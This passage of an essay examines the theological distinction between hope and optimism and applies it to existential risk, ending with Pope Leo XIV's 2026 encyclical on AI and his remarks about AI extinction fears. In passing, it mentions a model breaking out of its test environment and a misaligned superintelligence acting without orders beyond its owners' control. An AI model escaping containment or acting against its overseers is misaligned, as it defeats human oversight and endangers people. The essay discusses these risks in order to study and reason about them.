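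De La Torre goes on seeking justice, so his hopelessness is not despair as Aquinas and Pieper defined it. On the standard account, he even hopes for justice if he wants it and thinks it even barely possible, but he has given up expecting it to come. Moltmann and Eagleton gave up something similar when they rejected progress, and much of De La Torre's case is also against progress. The Christian Century describes his target as the myth that the world is moving inevitably toward God's kingdom and that history's victims are acceptable casualties along the way. Theologians who separate hope from optimism can accept this part of his case.

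They cannot agree with the rest of De La Torre's criticism, because he also objects to the promise at the center of Christian hope, that God will one day put everything right. *Hope Embracing Hopelessness* (2024), a reply published in *Process Studies*, contends that process theology can deal with his criticisms better than Moltmann can. Process theologians generally believe that God persuades creatures rather than controlling them, and so cannot guarantee the result. Hope without a guarantee gives comfortable people less excuse for inaction, but it is no longer independent of forecasts. If God may fail, believers have reason to worry that God is failing, and bad news about the world is some evidence of it.

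A second reply is historical. Slaveholders in the American South had preachers tell enslaved people to obey now and expect their reward in heaven, as De La Torre describes. But enslaved Christians also heard a promise of freedom in the exodus story, and Nat Turner, a preacher who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, believed that God's judgment was coming. Many civil rights marchers in the 1960s came from churches that taught the same resurrection as other churches. These examples show that hope has no fixed effect and that oppressed people have used it for their own ends, though they don't show that it usually helps them.

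De La Torre shows that hope can become an excuse for inaction, and that comfortable people should be slow to recommend it to people who are suffering. His criticism applies to more than optimism, because someone with no illusions about progress can still leave injustice for God to deal with. He doesn't show that hope generally has this effect, which would require comparing how people with and without it act, and his cases come from history's worst episodes. Showing that a belief causes harm also doesn't show that it is false.

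### Whether the distinction needs God

De La Torre's idea of acting without expecting to succeed is close to the best-known modern statement about hope and optimism, which came from a playwright rather than a theologian. Václav Havel had spent almost four years in prison for opposing Czechoslovakia's communist government. In a 1986 conversation with the journalist Karel Hvížďala, published in English as *Disturbing the Peace*, he said that hope is "the certainty that something makes sense", whatever comes of it, rather than a belief that events will go well. In a later essay, *Never Hope Against Hope*, Havel adds that hope is "not a prognostication" and calls it a state of mind rather than a state of the world.

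Three years after the conversation, the government fell and Havel became president. People who quote him now know that things turned out well, which makes the statement sound wiser than it might have if he had died in prison, though by his own account it would have been just as true.

Havel avoids the first objection because he makes no claim about outcomes. Christians cannot adopt his statement unchanged, because they hope that God will raise the dead and would not say that this hope remains intact whether or not he does. Paul told the Corinthians that their faith is futile if Christ has not been raised.

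Havel's certainty also depends partly on events. Sitting with a dying friend or telling the truth in court makes sense whatever happens next, but some work makes sense only if there will be people to benefit from it. Someone who plants an oak wood, or starts medical research that will take forty years, is counting on there being people who need timber or medicine, so a forecast of extinction bears on whether that work makes sense. Havel was thinking of a regime that might outlast him, and even under the worst such regime there would still have been Czechs to benefit from work like this.

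Havel says in *Disturbing the Peace* that the deepest hope is something "we get, as it were, from 'elsewhere,'" but he does not say where that is. A Christian will be tempted to name the source, but people without religious belief have taken courage from Havel without settling the question.

The American historian Christopher Lasch kept more of the Christian view. In *The True and Only Heaven* (1991), he set out to show that people can give up the idea of progress without losing heart. New Oxford Review's *Shocks of Recognition* quotes his argument that belief in progress weakens the willingness to sacrifice and is no cure for despair. Hope, he writes, "does not demand a belief in progress. It demands a belief in justice". He means a conviction that the wicked will suffer, that wrongs will be made right, and that nobody defies the underlying order of things with impunity. First Things' *Christopher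 Lasch and the Limits of Hope* interprets this as an attempt to revive the Christian virtue of hope for a democracy that relied on mere optimism.

Lasch does not mention God in that passage, but something has to make the wrongs right. Within history, the wicked often die rich and their victims stay dead. If Lasch means that justice usually wins in the long run, he believes in a kind of progress, which the historical record doesn't clearly support. If he means that justice wins in the end whatever happens in history, he needs a power beyond history that would do most of what Christians expect of God. De La Torre's objection also applies to Lasch's version of hope, since De La Torre thinks the conviction that wrongs will be made right excuses people from acting.

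The distinction between hope and optimism does not depend on belief in God. An atheist can accept a grave forecast, want a good outcome, and work for it because it is worth having. She can also agree with Havel that the work would be worth doing even if it failed. But without God, or something very like God, she cannot be confident that the dead will have justice and that what people lose in a catastrophe is not lost for good. Christians have that confidence if their belief is true, but it commits them to a claim about the outcome that neither Havel nor De La Torre has to defend.

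## Ratzinger's distinction applied to existential risk

Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI in 2005, made the claim about the final outcome that Havel avoided. He thought Christians could be certain of God's love beyond death, and that this certainty freed them from having to expect a perfect world within history. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (2024), Piotr Wygnanski uses this idea to argue for protecting humanity from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Wygnanski, a Catholic priest at Durham University with a background in electronic engineering, published the article in *New Blackfriars*, a journal of the English Dominicans. Ratzinger is a surprising source for this argument, since someone whose hope lies in eternity might seem to have less reason to worry about the next thousand years.

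### Eternity and the perfect future

The French philosopher Auguste Comte declared in the nineteenth century that the "slaves of God" would have no part in shaping the future. Ratzinger responded in a 1969 radio address. As Wygnanski recounts it, he agreed that people cannot live without a future, but denied that science could give them the one they need. Scientists can establish that they have applied a method correctly, he said, but this does not take them to "the heart of things". He didn't think that working for an anonymous collective would satisfy anyone either, because he believed the future people long for is an encounter with God.

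Wygnanski concludes that the distant future looks uncertain to secular people because of their philosophy, not because they lack data. But better data would help with one kind of uncertainty, which is whether human beings will be alive in the year 3000. Ratzinger's remarks bear only on another kind, which is whether that should matter to us now.

In a later lecture in Prague, Ratzinger compared people who live for a better world to Tantalus, who in Greek myth stands hungry beneath fruit that moves away whenever he reaches for it. Such people use up the present for the sake of a society that is "always only there for some future generations, as yet unknown." Those generations will in turn be working for later ones.

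Ratzinger describes the present and eternity as "interwoven", whereas the present and the future are separate. He understands God's kingdom as God's rule rather than a point in time, so it begins wherever people do what God wills. On this account, a woman who forgives her brother this afternoon already has a share in eternal life.

Tantalus is a much better image for the pursuit of a perfect society than for the pursuit of survival. Perfection recedes because standards rise and each generation makes new mistakes, but survival is something everyone alive already has. If a treaty prevents a nuclear war in 2030, the people who negotiated it can enjoy the result in 2031.

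In *Optimism as Ideology vs. Hope as Gift*, an excerpt from his book *The Yes of Jesus Christ* (1991), Ratzinger also criticizes optimism directly. He writes that ideological optimism is "an attempt to have death forgotten" by talking constantly about history's march toward the perfect society. He accepts that some progress is real, but argues that an individual who dies has no lasting share in it unless there is a future beyond death. His claim about the motive behind optimism is hard to check, and it cannot be true of everyone who believes in progress, since a doctor may expect medicine to keep improving and still prepare for her own death.

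Ratzinger's own account of hope, in *On Hope* (1985), begins with fear. Beneath everyday fears, he finds the fear of a life without love. He had heard about a boy who, when his professor told him after his confirmation to be grateful to his parents for giving him life, answered that he would much rather not be alive. If the worst fear is of losing love altogether, Ratzinger reasons, then the greatest hope is for a love that nothing can take away. No human being can offer this, because human beings die. Ratzinger recognizes that needing such a love doesn't mean people will receive it, and he asks whether we might be absurd creatures who need the impossible. His answer comes from faith in Christ's death and resurrection.

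Ratzinger uses Pieper's book and Plügge's patients in this essay, but disagrees with Pieper on one point. As Ratzinger reads him, Pieper thought that any anticipation of fulfillment contradicted hope. Ratzinger thinks hope requires a foretaste of what is hoped for, and that faith supplies one. Wygnanski's argument depends on this, because eternity can affect how people act now only if they already have some contact with it.

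### Greater and lesser hopes

As pope, Ratzinger wrote *Spe Salvi* (2007), an encyclical (a formal letter to the church) about hope. It belongs to a tradition that Pope Leo XIV has since applied to AI. The encyclical's main example is Josephine Bakhita, who was born in Darfur in about 1869. Slave traders kidnapped her at nine, and she was sold five times and flogged so often that she bore 144 scars. For years the most she could hope for was a less cruel master. In Italy she heard of a God who knew her and was waiting for her, and she came to believe that her life was good whatever happened to her.

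Benedict uses the story to illustrate the difference between everyday hopes and what he calls the great hope. It is also relevant to De La Torre's charge that hope keeps oppressed people quiet, because in Bakhita's case, at least, hope for eternity led to disobedience. When her owners wanted to take her back to Sudan, she refused to go because she did not want to be separated from God again.

Benedict argues in the encyclical that no generation can build a perfect world for the next, because moral decisions do not accumulate the way knowledge and inventions do. People are free, so every generation has to choose again, and it can learn from its predecessors or reject what they learned. A society that guaranteed its own goodness forever would have to abolish this freedom, and so would not be good. Benedict quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that progress, seen accurately, runs from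 the sling to the atom bomb. He adds that science can destroy humanity unless something outside science steers it.

This is a good reason to expect that technology will keep increasing the harm that human failure can do. Benedict may underrate how long moral gains can last, since the legal abolition of slavery has held for generations in most of the world. But he needs only the weaker claim that people could still undo such gains.

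Ratzinger writes that people need "the greater and lesser hopes that keep us going day by day", including a kind visit, the healing of a wound or a favorable end to a crisis. But he thinks that without the great hope, efforts to improve the world will either exhaust people or turn them into fanatics. This is too strong as a general rule, since many unbelievers have worked for decades on causes such as disarmament without becoming exhausted or fanatical. It may still be true of some people, particularly when their cause is failing.

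The encyclical is awkward to cite on behalf of future generations because Benedict writes that "a hope that does not concern me personally is not a real hope", and that a perfect world may be a hope for later people but not for him. Pieper had made nearly the same claim, and parents' hopes for their grandchildren count against both of them. Benedict qualifies his statement by saying that he cannot be happy without others or in opposition to them. He later adds that Christian hope is always hope for others too, and that it is active, so that "we struggle to prevent things moving towards the 'perverse end'."

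The phrase "perverse end" comes from Immanuel Kant, who in 1794 imagined Christianity losing its power to inspire love, followed by a short reign of fear and self-interest. Kant meant moral ruin, so applying the phrase to extinction stretches it. The extension is natural, though, because Benedict also wants Christians to free the world from "poisons and contaminations that could destroy the present and the future."

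### Moltmann's side of the dispute

Ratzinger wrote his textbook *Eschatology* in the mid-1970s. By then, according to Church Life Journal's *Benedict XVI*, many theologians had come to associate God's kingdom more with transforming an unjust world than with heaven and the afterlife. Moltmann's theology of hope was the best-known Protestant example. Ratzinger said he did not want eschatology "always to be transformed into political theology of whatever kind."

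He objected that the mixture damages both politics and faith. Politics needs reason, which means working with limited aims and correcting mistakes. People who expect a political program to bring about God's kingdom will find it hard to admit that the program has failed. The English abstract of *Eschatologia i utopia* (2018), a Polish edition of another of his essays from the 1970s, describes this as the danger of trying to bring the messiah's thousand-year kingdom down to earth by political measures. He thought faith suffers too, because it becomes one of many competing promises of a better society.

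This is a fair warning, but Moltmann had also said that only God could bring the kingdom. Their actual disagreement was about what Christians should hope for in the meantime. Moltmann (2008) made his case in *Horizons of Hope*, a review of Benedict's encyclical that compared it with *Gaudium et Spes*, the 1965 document in which the Second Vatican Council addressed the modern world. The council had begun with the joys and griefs that Christians share with everyone, especially the poor. In Moltmann's view, Benedict wrote for church insiders and divided people into believers, who have hope, and everyone else, who has none.

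Moltmann mainly objected that Benedict had reduced hope to the happiness of souls in eternal life. He thought Benedict had left out the prophets' promises, the groaning creation that Paul describes and the new earth where justice dwells. Without them, he wrote, Christian hope is hard to distinguish from Gnosticism, the ancient belief that salvation means escape from the material world. He also thought that criticizing faith in progress after two world wars was like killing a corpse. He answered Benedict's claim that a world without God is a world without hope by pointing out that a world with God has also contained resignation, and terror in God's name. In *Teologija nade nekad i sad*, a lecture he gave in Zagreb that September, he added that Benedict had said too little in the encyclical about the part lay people play in building a better world.

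Some of Moltmann's criticism is unfair. He lists the resurrection of the body among the things Benedict left out, but Benedict affirms it and says that the strongest argument for eternal life is that history's injustices cannot be the last word. Benedict also criticizes modern Christians for caring too much about individual salvation. Moltmann is right that the encyclical contains little about the earth's own future or political goals such as human rights. His charge about insiders also has some force, because Benedict says that people who do not know God lack the hope that sustains a whole life.

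The dispute affects how a Christian would think about human extinction. Moltmann believed that God had promised to renew this earth, so its ruin would damage something God intends to keep. For Benedict, humanity's survival would be an everyday hope, though a large one. Neither man guaranteed that humanity would survive, and both told Christians to resist threats to it.

### The problem of caring about distant people

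Wygnanski begins with a concern shared by many secular philosophers, that people have known for years about the risks of nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI but have done little about them. He cites a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. That was the typical estimate among the study's subject experts, while its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance at about 1%. He also draws on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. The longtermist Toby Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to do himself serious harm but not yet mature enough to avoid it.

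Reducing these risks requires sacrifices now, many of them for people who will live long after us. Wygnanski goes through four kinds of motive that the psychologist Daniel Batson distinguished, and finds each of them weak:

- Self-interest gives people little reason to help distant descendants, who can do nothing for them in return.
- Sympathy is hard to feel for people who may never exist.
- Loyalty weakens as the group grows, so a person's family and country count for more than all of future humanity.
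- Moral principle runs into unsolved puzzles, such as how people who do not yet exist can have rights, or how to weigh an almost infinite amount of possible good and bad.

He concludes that none of these reliably moves people to accept a loss when they have pressing needs closer to home. He is not trying to prove that we have duties to future people. Many of his readers already accept these duties but don't act on them, much as Paul complained that he did not do the good he wanted.

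Wygnanski draws a two-part solution from Ratzinger. The first part is that a future good is always separated from us by time. He says that if humanity never colonizes the galaxy, it will make "very little difference to me". A believer is not separated from eternity in this way, because her life with God has already begun, and this can change how she sees people who are not yet born.

The second part is the Body of Christ, Paul's image of believers as the parts of a single body. Ratzinger took this to include the dead and those still to come. He asked how anyone could be fully at peace after death while others were still suffering because of what that person had done. He thought nobody takes a final place until the whole body is complete. Suppose an executive releases a dangerous technology and dies rich in 2040, and people are still suffering from the damage in 2090. On Ratzinger's account,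 he and those people are still connected after his death.

This is the article's most concrete link between eternity and the future, and it supports more than Wygnanski claims. He set self-interest aside because future people can do nothing for us, but if my own final peace depends on how they fare, then their welfare is in my interest.

### Whether eternity makes survival matter more

A person may have no trouble caring about extinction if it could happen soon. Evan Hubinger's estimate concerned the next decade, when most of the victims would be people alive today. Wanting to prevent their deaths does not require a spiritual bond with people in the distant future. Wygnanski's problem is more relevant to slower dangers, and to the question of how much worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone now living.

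Ratzinger's contrast between the future and eternity is also too sharp. A couple who will adopt a child in June may paint the spare room in April, so the child changes their lives before arriving. Ratzinger could answer that only their expectation is present in April, not the child. But a believer's expectation of eternal life would change what she does even if it were mistaken, so her changed behavior does not show that eternity itself has reached her.

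Wygnanski mentions secular reasons for concern about extinction that apply to our lives now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has asked why future generations matter to us, and others have argued that much of the meaning in our lives depends on assuming that humanity has a long future. A historian or a cancer researcher could feel that loss of meaning as soon as she learned that nobody would come after her. Wygnanski thinks such reasons would complement his own, which seems right, but they also show that secular people have more motives for concern than his survey suggests.

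A more serious problem is that people who never exist cannot be members of the Body of Christ. If humanity dies out in 2036, the people who would have been born in 2090 are neither suffering nor missing from the body. The bond Wygnanski describes gives believers a reason to treat any future people well, but it does not obviously give them a reason to ensure that future people exist.

Wygnanski had offered a better answer to this two years earlier in *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022 under the name Peter Wyg. There he borrows from the disarmament writer Jonathan Schell the idea of a parental love that "begins even before any child exists." He believes that God wants humanity to continue, just as parents can want a child before they have one, and that Christians can share this wish. He also considers what extinction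 would prevent. Augustine never heard Gregorian themes in the motets of Maurice Duruflé, and Christians in later millennia might discover forms of prayer and music that nobody can imagine today.

Hope for eternity could still make survival matter less. Ratzinger said in Prague that "nothing that is good goes for nothing". This comforts someone whose work has failed, but it also makes the failure less terrible. If God keeps everything good and raises the dead, extinction is a much smaller loss than it is on an atheist's view. A believer with $10,000 to give away might then reasonably choose a mission that could bring people to God over a campaign for AI safety, since eternal life is worth more than any number of extra years on earth.

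Wygnanski replies, following Augustine, that history is a "time of mercy" in which people can still turn to God, so cutting it short would deprive an enormous number of people of that chance. The strength of this reply depends on how many of them would take it. A Christian who expects most people to be damned would find the argument much less attractive, because a longer history would also mean more damnation. Benedict is fairly hopeful, and supposes in his encyclical that the great majority keep some inner openness to God.

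Ratzinger's writings suggest another way this hope might help with prevention, which Wygnanski mentions only in passing. The Letter to the Hebrews praises Christians who accepted the loss of their property because they had something better. Benedict contrasts their endurance with shrinking back from a truth that may be dangerous to speak. An engineer who believes her company is taking reckless risks could lose a fortune in shares and most of her friends if she says so. If her security does not rest on these things, she may find it easier to speak. The same detachment could lead someone else to care less about what happens to the world, especially if it comes without love for other people.

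Like Tanner, Wygnanski shows only that this kind of hope is consistent with working for other people, in his case future generations. He offers no evidence about what believers actually do.

### Whether God would let humanity fail

Wygnanski's earlier essay makes the bolder claim that God might allow humanity to destroy itself. Christians have long known that an individual can waste the life God intended. He argues that humanity could fail in the same way as a species now that it can wipe itself out, and that believers who assume otherwise are presumptuous. He acknowledges that Aquinas regarded a universe without human beings as an impossible supposition.

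Part of Wygnanski's case comes from Christopher Hays and other scholars, who argue that God has not fixed the date of Christ's return and that human conduct can hasten or delay it. Early Christians seem to have thought something similar, and Tertullian wrote of praying for the end to be delayed. Wygnanski then asks why anyone should treat Christ's return as "history's safety net in case of man-made calamity." But God could leave the date open and still ensure that Christ returns before humanity goes extinct, just as a father may let his daughter decide when to leave a party and still be certain to collect her before the building closes.

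The first long reply came from a commenter who had grown up Catholic and left the faith. The commenter pointed out that the creeds say Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, and that Paul writes of believers who will still be alive on that day. Some people must therefore be alive when Christ returns. On this reading, Christians cannot accept that humanity might die out first without giving up something central to their religion.

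Another participant thought this would not give anyone an excuse to relax. While writing the comment, they had been certain they would finish it, and they finished it because they worked on it. A prophecy that humanity will survive could come true in the same way, through the work of people who prevent disasters. The former Catholic replied that this leaves God with nothing to do. Christians believe that God acts in the world, so if humanity did destroy itself, God's actions as well as ours would have to be different.

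Wygnanski answered that believers already live with this tension in their own lives, since people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the road. His critic thought the comparison failed because scripture says that some individuals will be lost, but not that humanity might die out before Christ returns. The objection was therefore about what God has promised, and no theory of free will could resolve it.

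The critic has the stronger argument about the texts. Wygnanski can say that their writers had no idea that people might destroy themselves, but a believer still would not know which part of the promise to revise. He also weakens his position by asking whether God's promise to make Abraham's descendants as numerous as the stars might be literally true. A sympathetic commenter followed up on the idea and estimated 300 billion trillion descendants, far more than the earth could support. If God had promised that many, humanity could not die out for a very long time.

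This disagreement matters for the distinction between hope and optimism, because a Christian who agrees with the critic has to put the chance of extinction before Christ's return at zero, and her faith then contradicts some forecasts. Wygnanski avoids that conflict, but only by giving up an assurance that many Christians find in the creed. That assurance offers little comfort about a catastrophe that kills billions, since the promise would still be fulfilled if a few thousand people survived or if Christ returned in the catastrophe's last hour.

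### Trust in God and checking the brakes

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener asks whether trust in God excuses Christians from preventing extinction. He first considers road accidents. A Christian may believe that whatever happens on the roads has its place in God's plan, and may find this consoling. But she should still stop at red lights and check her brakes as carefully as anyone else, because nobody can work out how to drive from purposes that only God understands. Riedener says this kind of hope "must be distinguished from optimism that accidents won't occur."

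Extinction might be an exception if God had a special reason to prevent it. Riedener considers whether God would refuse to let creatures made in his own image perish, or whether Christ's work would have been pointless if humanity died out two thousand years later. He also considers God's promise to Noah, but it rules out only another flood. He is not persuaded, since God has allowed every misery we know of, and the Bible contains more about a terrible end than about a long and happy future. Even if extinction were less likely for these reasons, a believer who relied on them and took no precautions would be guilty of presumption in Aquinas's sense.

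The philosopher Dominic Roser has suggested that Christians may give up some control. In a footnote, Riedener says he finds this unstable. He thinks God's existence must call for either full caution or none, and cannot see why it would justify limited trust. But limited trust is coherent. If a believer thought that God would prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise kill everyone, a measure that cuts the risk by one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average instead of 80 million. That would still be reason enough to take it.

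She has no basis for the figure of one half. The Bible does not say how often God prevents disasters, and past rescues are as poor a guide as they were for Moltmann. She therefore has no grounds for being less careful than her unbelieving neighbor.

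## Pope Leo XIV on AI, fear and hope, 2026

Riedener's advice to trust God and still check the brakes is close to what Pope Leo XIV told Catholics about AI in 2026. Leo set out his view in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical signed on May 15 and released on May 25. In September, reporters on his plane asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity. He said he took the experts' concerns seriously and that he slept at night. It is not obvious whether his calm came from the hope he had offered in the encyclical or from some optimism he also expressed on the plane.

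### Between enthusiasm and fear

Leo signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 response to the treatment of factory workers. In his address at the launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), he compared AI to the industrial transformation of that time and said its consequences might be even greater.

In paragraph 14 of the encyclical, Leo rejects both naive enthusiasm and unfounded fear. This wording allows for enthusiasm and fear that have good grounds. A man who thinks his phone is plotting against him has an unfounded fear, but an engineer who has watched a model break out of its test environment has some reason to fear the next one. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what AI systems do, so Leo's moral advice depends partly on facts.

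In his address, Leo said more simply, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". He also asked his listeners to stay awake, quoting Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Paul was writing about the day of the Lord, which he expected to come like a thief in the night, when people were talking about peace and security. A couple of verses later he tells his readers to wear the hope of salvation as a helmet, so for Paul alertness and hope belong together. Leo applies the alertness to technology but doesn't suggest that AI is the catastrophe Paul had in mind.

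In chapter five of the encyclical, Leo commends a healthy realism. Moltmann distrusted the word "realism" because he thought many self-described realists had given up on anything changing. Leo evidently thinks a person can look hard at the facts without concluding that nothing will change.

### Nehemiah's wall

Leo's model of hopeful work is Nehemiah, whom he discusses near the start of the encyclical (paragraph 8) and again near the end (paragraph 241). In the Bible, Nehemiah serves wine to the king of Persia. He hears that the walls of Jerusalem are in ruins, gets permission to go there, and persuades the inhabitants to rebuild them. Many families repair the stretch nearest their own house. In his address, Leo describes Nehemiah gathering "discouraged people" and says the image of a wall does not justify shutting anyone out.

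Leo connected this with the floods he saw in 2017 while working in Peru, which buried homes and roads in the north of the country in mud. He said he learned there that rebuilding also means repairing bonds, restoring trust and "reawakening hope in the future", and that nobody rebuilds alone. These are everyday hopes, which Benedict XVI called lesser ones, and Leo clearly thinks they deserve a Christian's effort.

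Nehemiah also took precautions. Before he told anyone his plan, he rode around the walls at night to inspect the damage. When he learned that neighboring peoples were planning an attack, he and the builders prayed and posted guards where it was likely to come. From then on, half his men held spears while the other half built, and they finished the walls in 52 days. If he is a model of hope, people can have hope and still use forecasts.

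The example has a serious limit, because Nehemiah's Jerusalem and the flooded towns in Peru had survivors who could rebuild, but human extinction would leave nobody to do so. Moltmann made the same point about learning from a nuclear war. The wall's purpose was to keep the next army out, which is a better comparison for preventing extinction.

Leo ended his address with a larger hope, for what earlier popes called a "civilization of love". He called this "not a naïve dream" but a direction, and a path that Christ opens within history. That sounds more like Moltmann than like Benedict, who doubted that moral progress accumulates. But Leo prays for this civilization, asking God to let it "mature in history", rather than predicting that it will arrive, which would be optimism on a grand scale. As Lash argued about Julian of Norwich, a person can ask for something without predicting it.

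### Mary's song and what cannot be lost

The encyclical closes with Mary. In Luke's Gospel, when she is pregnant with Jesus, she sings that God has brought down the powerful from their thrones, lifted up the lowly and filled the hungry with good things. Leo observes in paragraph 243 that nothing around her had changed when she sang this. Herod was still king and the hungry had not been fed, yet she describes their rescue in the past tense.

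Mary ends the song with the reason for her hope, which is that God has remembered his promise to Abraham. Paul gives the same reason for Abraham's own hope. Mary was not extrapolating from events in Judea, and the song would have been a poor forecast for her country, since Roman soldiers destroyed Jerusalem about seventy-five years later. This makes it a good example of hope that does not depend on circumstances. It is less help with extinction, because Mary sings about what God does for the poor and not about how long there will be people on earth.

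Leo also claims, in paragraph 233, that nothing authentically human will be lost. This makes sense only as a claim about what God keeps and restores at the end, as Pieper and Ratzinger also believed. As a claim about history it would be false, because languages have died out, libraries have burned, and armies have wiped out whole peoples. Read as a claim about the end, it is compatible with human extinction and offers no reason to expect survival, though a frightened reader could take it to mean that AI will not destroy anything that matters.

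The sentence is one of the most comforting in the letter when read this way, but like Ratzinger's version, it also makes extinction seem a smaller loss.

### Extinction and loss of control

Leo's encyclical does not estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Craig Thompson (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay named after the letter and published in the Australian journal On Line Opinion, says it contains no numbers or extrapolated graphs. Thompson thinks Leo's main concern is our "continuing capacity to hurt each other", despite thousands of years of moral teaching. The dangers he picks out from the letter all involve people using machines badly or letting others suffer from their use. They include a technocratic way of thinking, indifference to what happens to workers, and the convenience of AI in war.

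Leo XIV's address in May had the same emphasis and did not mention extinction. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he spoke of autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively." He also described algorithms that can keep people from healthcare or employment because their data reflect prejudice.

Leo said that AI needs to be "disarmed", a word he chose to get attention. He meant that people should free it from the logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and he compared this with the church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than it fits Hubinger's fear, because a nuclear bomb has no aims of its own and someone has to launch it. A misaligned superintelligence might act without orders, even if its owners meant well. A company could give up every military contract,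 share its profits with the poor and still build a system it could not control.

Leo acknowledged in the same address that the church does "not possess technical answers", which is a fair reason to leave alignment to specialists. But readers who come to the letter because they have heard that AI may kill everyone will find that it is mostly about other dangers. Many of those dangers are already here, so this focus was reasonable in May, but by September many more people were asking about extinction.

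### Thompson on hope and numbers

Thompson thinks the letter is hopeful because it has no numbers. Optimism and pessimism about AI both depend on quantities, such as how fast it is improving and how large it will become. People put these into an equation, multiply by "a speculative constant", and feel optimistic or pessimistic depending on the result. Thompson complains that such calculations usually keep us within outcomes that were already in the premises. "Hope does not calculate", Thompson writes. To hope is to propose a different future, as Mary does in her song, and to ask how we would act now if we were heading there.

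This usefully describes where the letter's authority comes from. Leo's claim that every person is irreplaceable does not depend on a trend, so a few bad months for AI safety do not weaken it. Thompson also makes the good point that the people Leo criticizes have hopes too. An executive who wants to automate most jobs has a vision of a better world, so the question is which hope we should act on.

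But the same point shows that Thompson's account of hope is incomplete. If hope is a vision that people posit and then live by, the executive has it as much as Mary does. Aquinas and Moltmann would say that Mary's hope differs because it relies on God to keep a promise. Thompson does connect Leo's hope with the Incarnation, the belief that God became human, but emphasizes the vision more than the God who is supposed to bring it about.

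Thompson also says that hope means living as if the vision were already our present reality. Feuding neighbors might well make peace this way, by behaving like friends before they are, but governments that distrust each other should not skip the inspections in an AI treaty just because they look forward to a world in which nobody cheats.

The letter also relies more on forecasting than Thompson suggests. Thompson says it is not optimistic, because Leo can point to no growth in our moral capacity, and not pessimistic, because he sees no downward spiral. But if Leo observes that people have hurt each other for thousands of years and plans for them to continue, he is extrapolating from a steady trend. The extrapolation is probably safe, and Leo needs it, because there would be much less reason to worry about giving people powerful machines if they were about to become reliably good.

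### Whether policy can do without forecasts

Thompson concedes that the letter has a political weakness, an "apparent lack of realism about what is likely to happen next" and about what we should do given the probabilities. Thompson also considers this a strength, because it lets Leo present values very different from those that now prevail. Still, Thompson allows that perhaps such calculations "are required of us."

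Some policies need hardly any forecasting. If it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, a government should forbid it whether the machine makes mistakes in one case in ten or one in a million. If a hospital's software is turning away patients because of biased data, officials can examine the records and order the hospital to stop. Leo's moral claims provide much of the justification for policy in cases like these, where the act is wrong in itself or the harm is already happening.

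Extinction is different because it has never happened to us, so there are no past cases to examine. Officials have to rely on estimates, however poor. Suppose they are considering a one-year pause in training the most powerful models. Leo mentions engineers whose technologies could relieve "immense suffering", so he would presumably agree that delay can do harm. As an invented figure, say that a million people would die because new treatments came a year later.

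If the pause cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves an average of 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive and is well worth it. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth of a point, it saves 800,000 and, counting only people now alive, causes more deaths than it prevents. An official who cares equally about every person would support the pause under the first forecast and might oppose it under the second, without any change in her values.

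Thompson could fairly reply that someone has to decide what goes into the calculation. A company might count a year's lost revenue but leave out the people who lose their jobs, and an economist might count only people now living, as the example did. Leo's insistence that nobody be left at the margins bears on those decisions, which people should make before they calculate. Policy therefore needs both values and forecasts, and a pope's letter is a more natural source for the values.

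Leo had shown interest in slowing AI down before the warnings of September, including Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, published in the Jesuit magazine America on September 16, points out that he was talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium." People can want a slowdown for reasons besides extinction, for example to give workers and lawmakers time to adjust. But how long a pause should last and which models it should cover depend on what people think will happen without it. A pause would reduce the risk of extinction only if people used the time to make progress on alignment or agree on rules.

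### The answer on the plane

Leo spoke about the catastrophe more directly in late September, during a four-day visit to France. Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026) reports that he said AI should remain a tool for people rather than displace or ultimately destroy them. On the flight home on September 28, a reporter asked whether he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe or even end the human race. Leo answered that he was not "in panic mode" and that "I sleep at night," according to Mares's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (2026).

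He then said that the concerns of many AI experts "should be taken seriously". He did not think they were "fake news", or that people had made them up for financial or other benefit. His view conflicts with the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their own value.

The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) calls Leo's remark an apparent rebuke of Donald Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly the week before that such fears were a "hoax". Leo also criticized Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Leo had just read that Huang had found a way to put guardrails into certain AI models, and said this was the same man who wanted no limits and no government regulation.

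Asked what the United States and China should do, Leo said it would be irresponsible to "close our eyes" to the risks, but he named neither country. In Mares's account, he wanted political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organizations to sit down together, and he did not ask for a pause. He also mentioned the Vatican's own commission on AI. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) explains that the commission began by coordinating the use of AI inside Vatican City and examining its risks and benefits. Since the encyclical came out, people in many fields have contacted the Vatican. Leo said the aim was now to promote dialogue and study, and to find ways to keep AI from reaching a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation."

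"I am relatively optimistic that that can happen," he added, because he thought enough people were seriously interested. But he said they had to keep working: "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing's going to happen."

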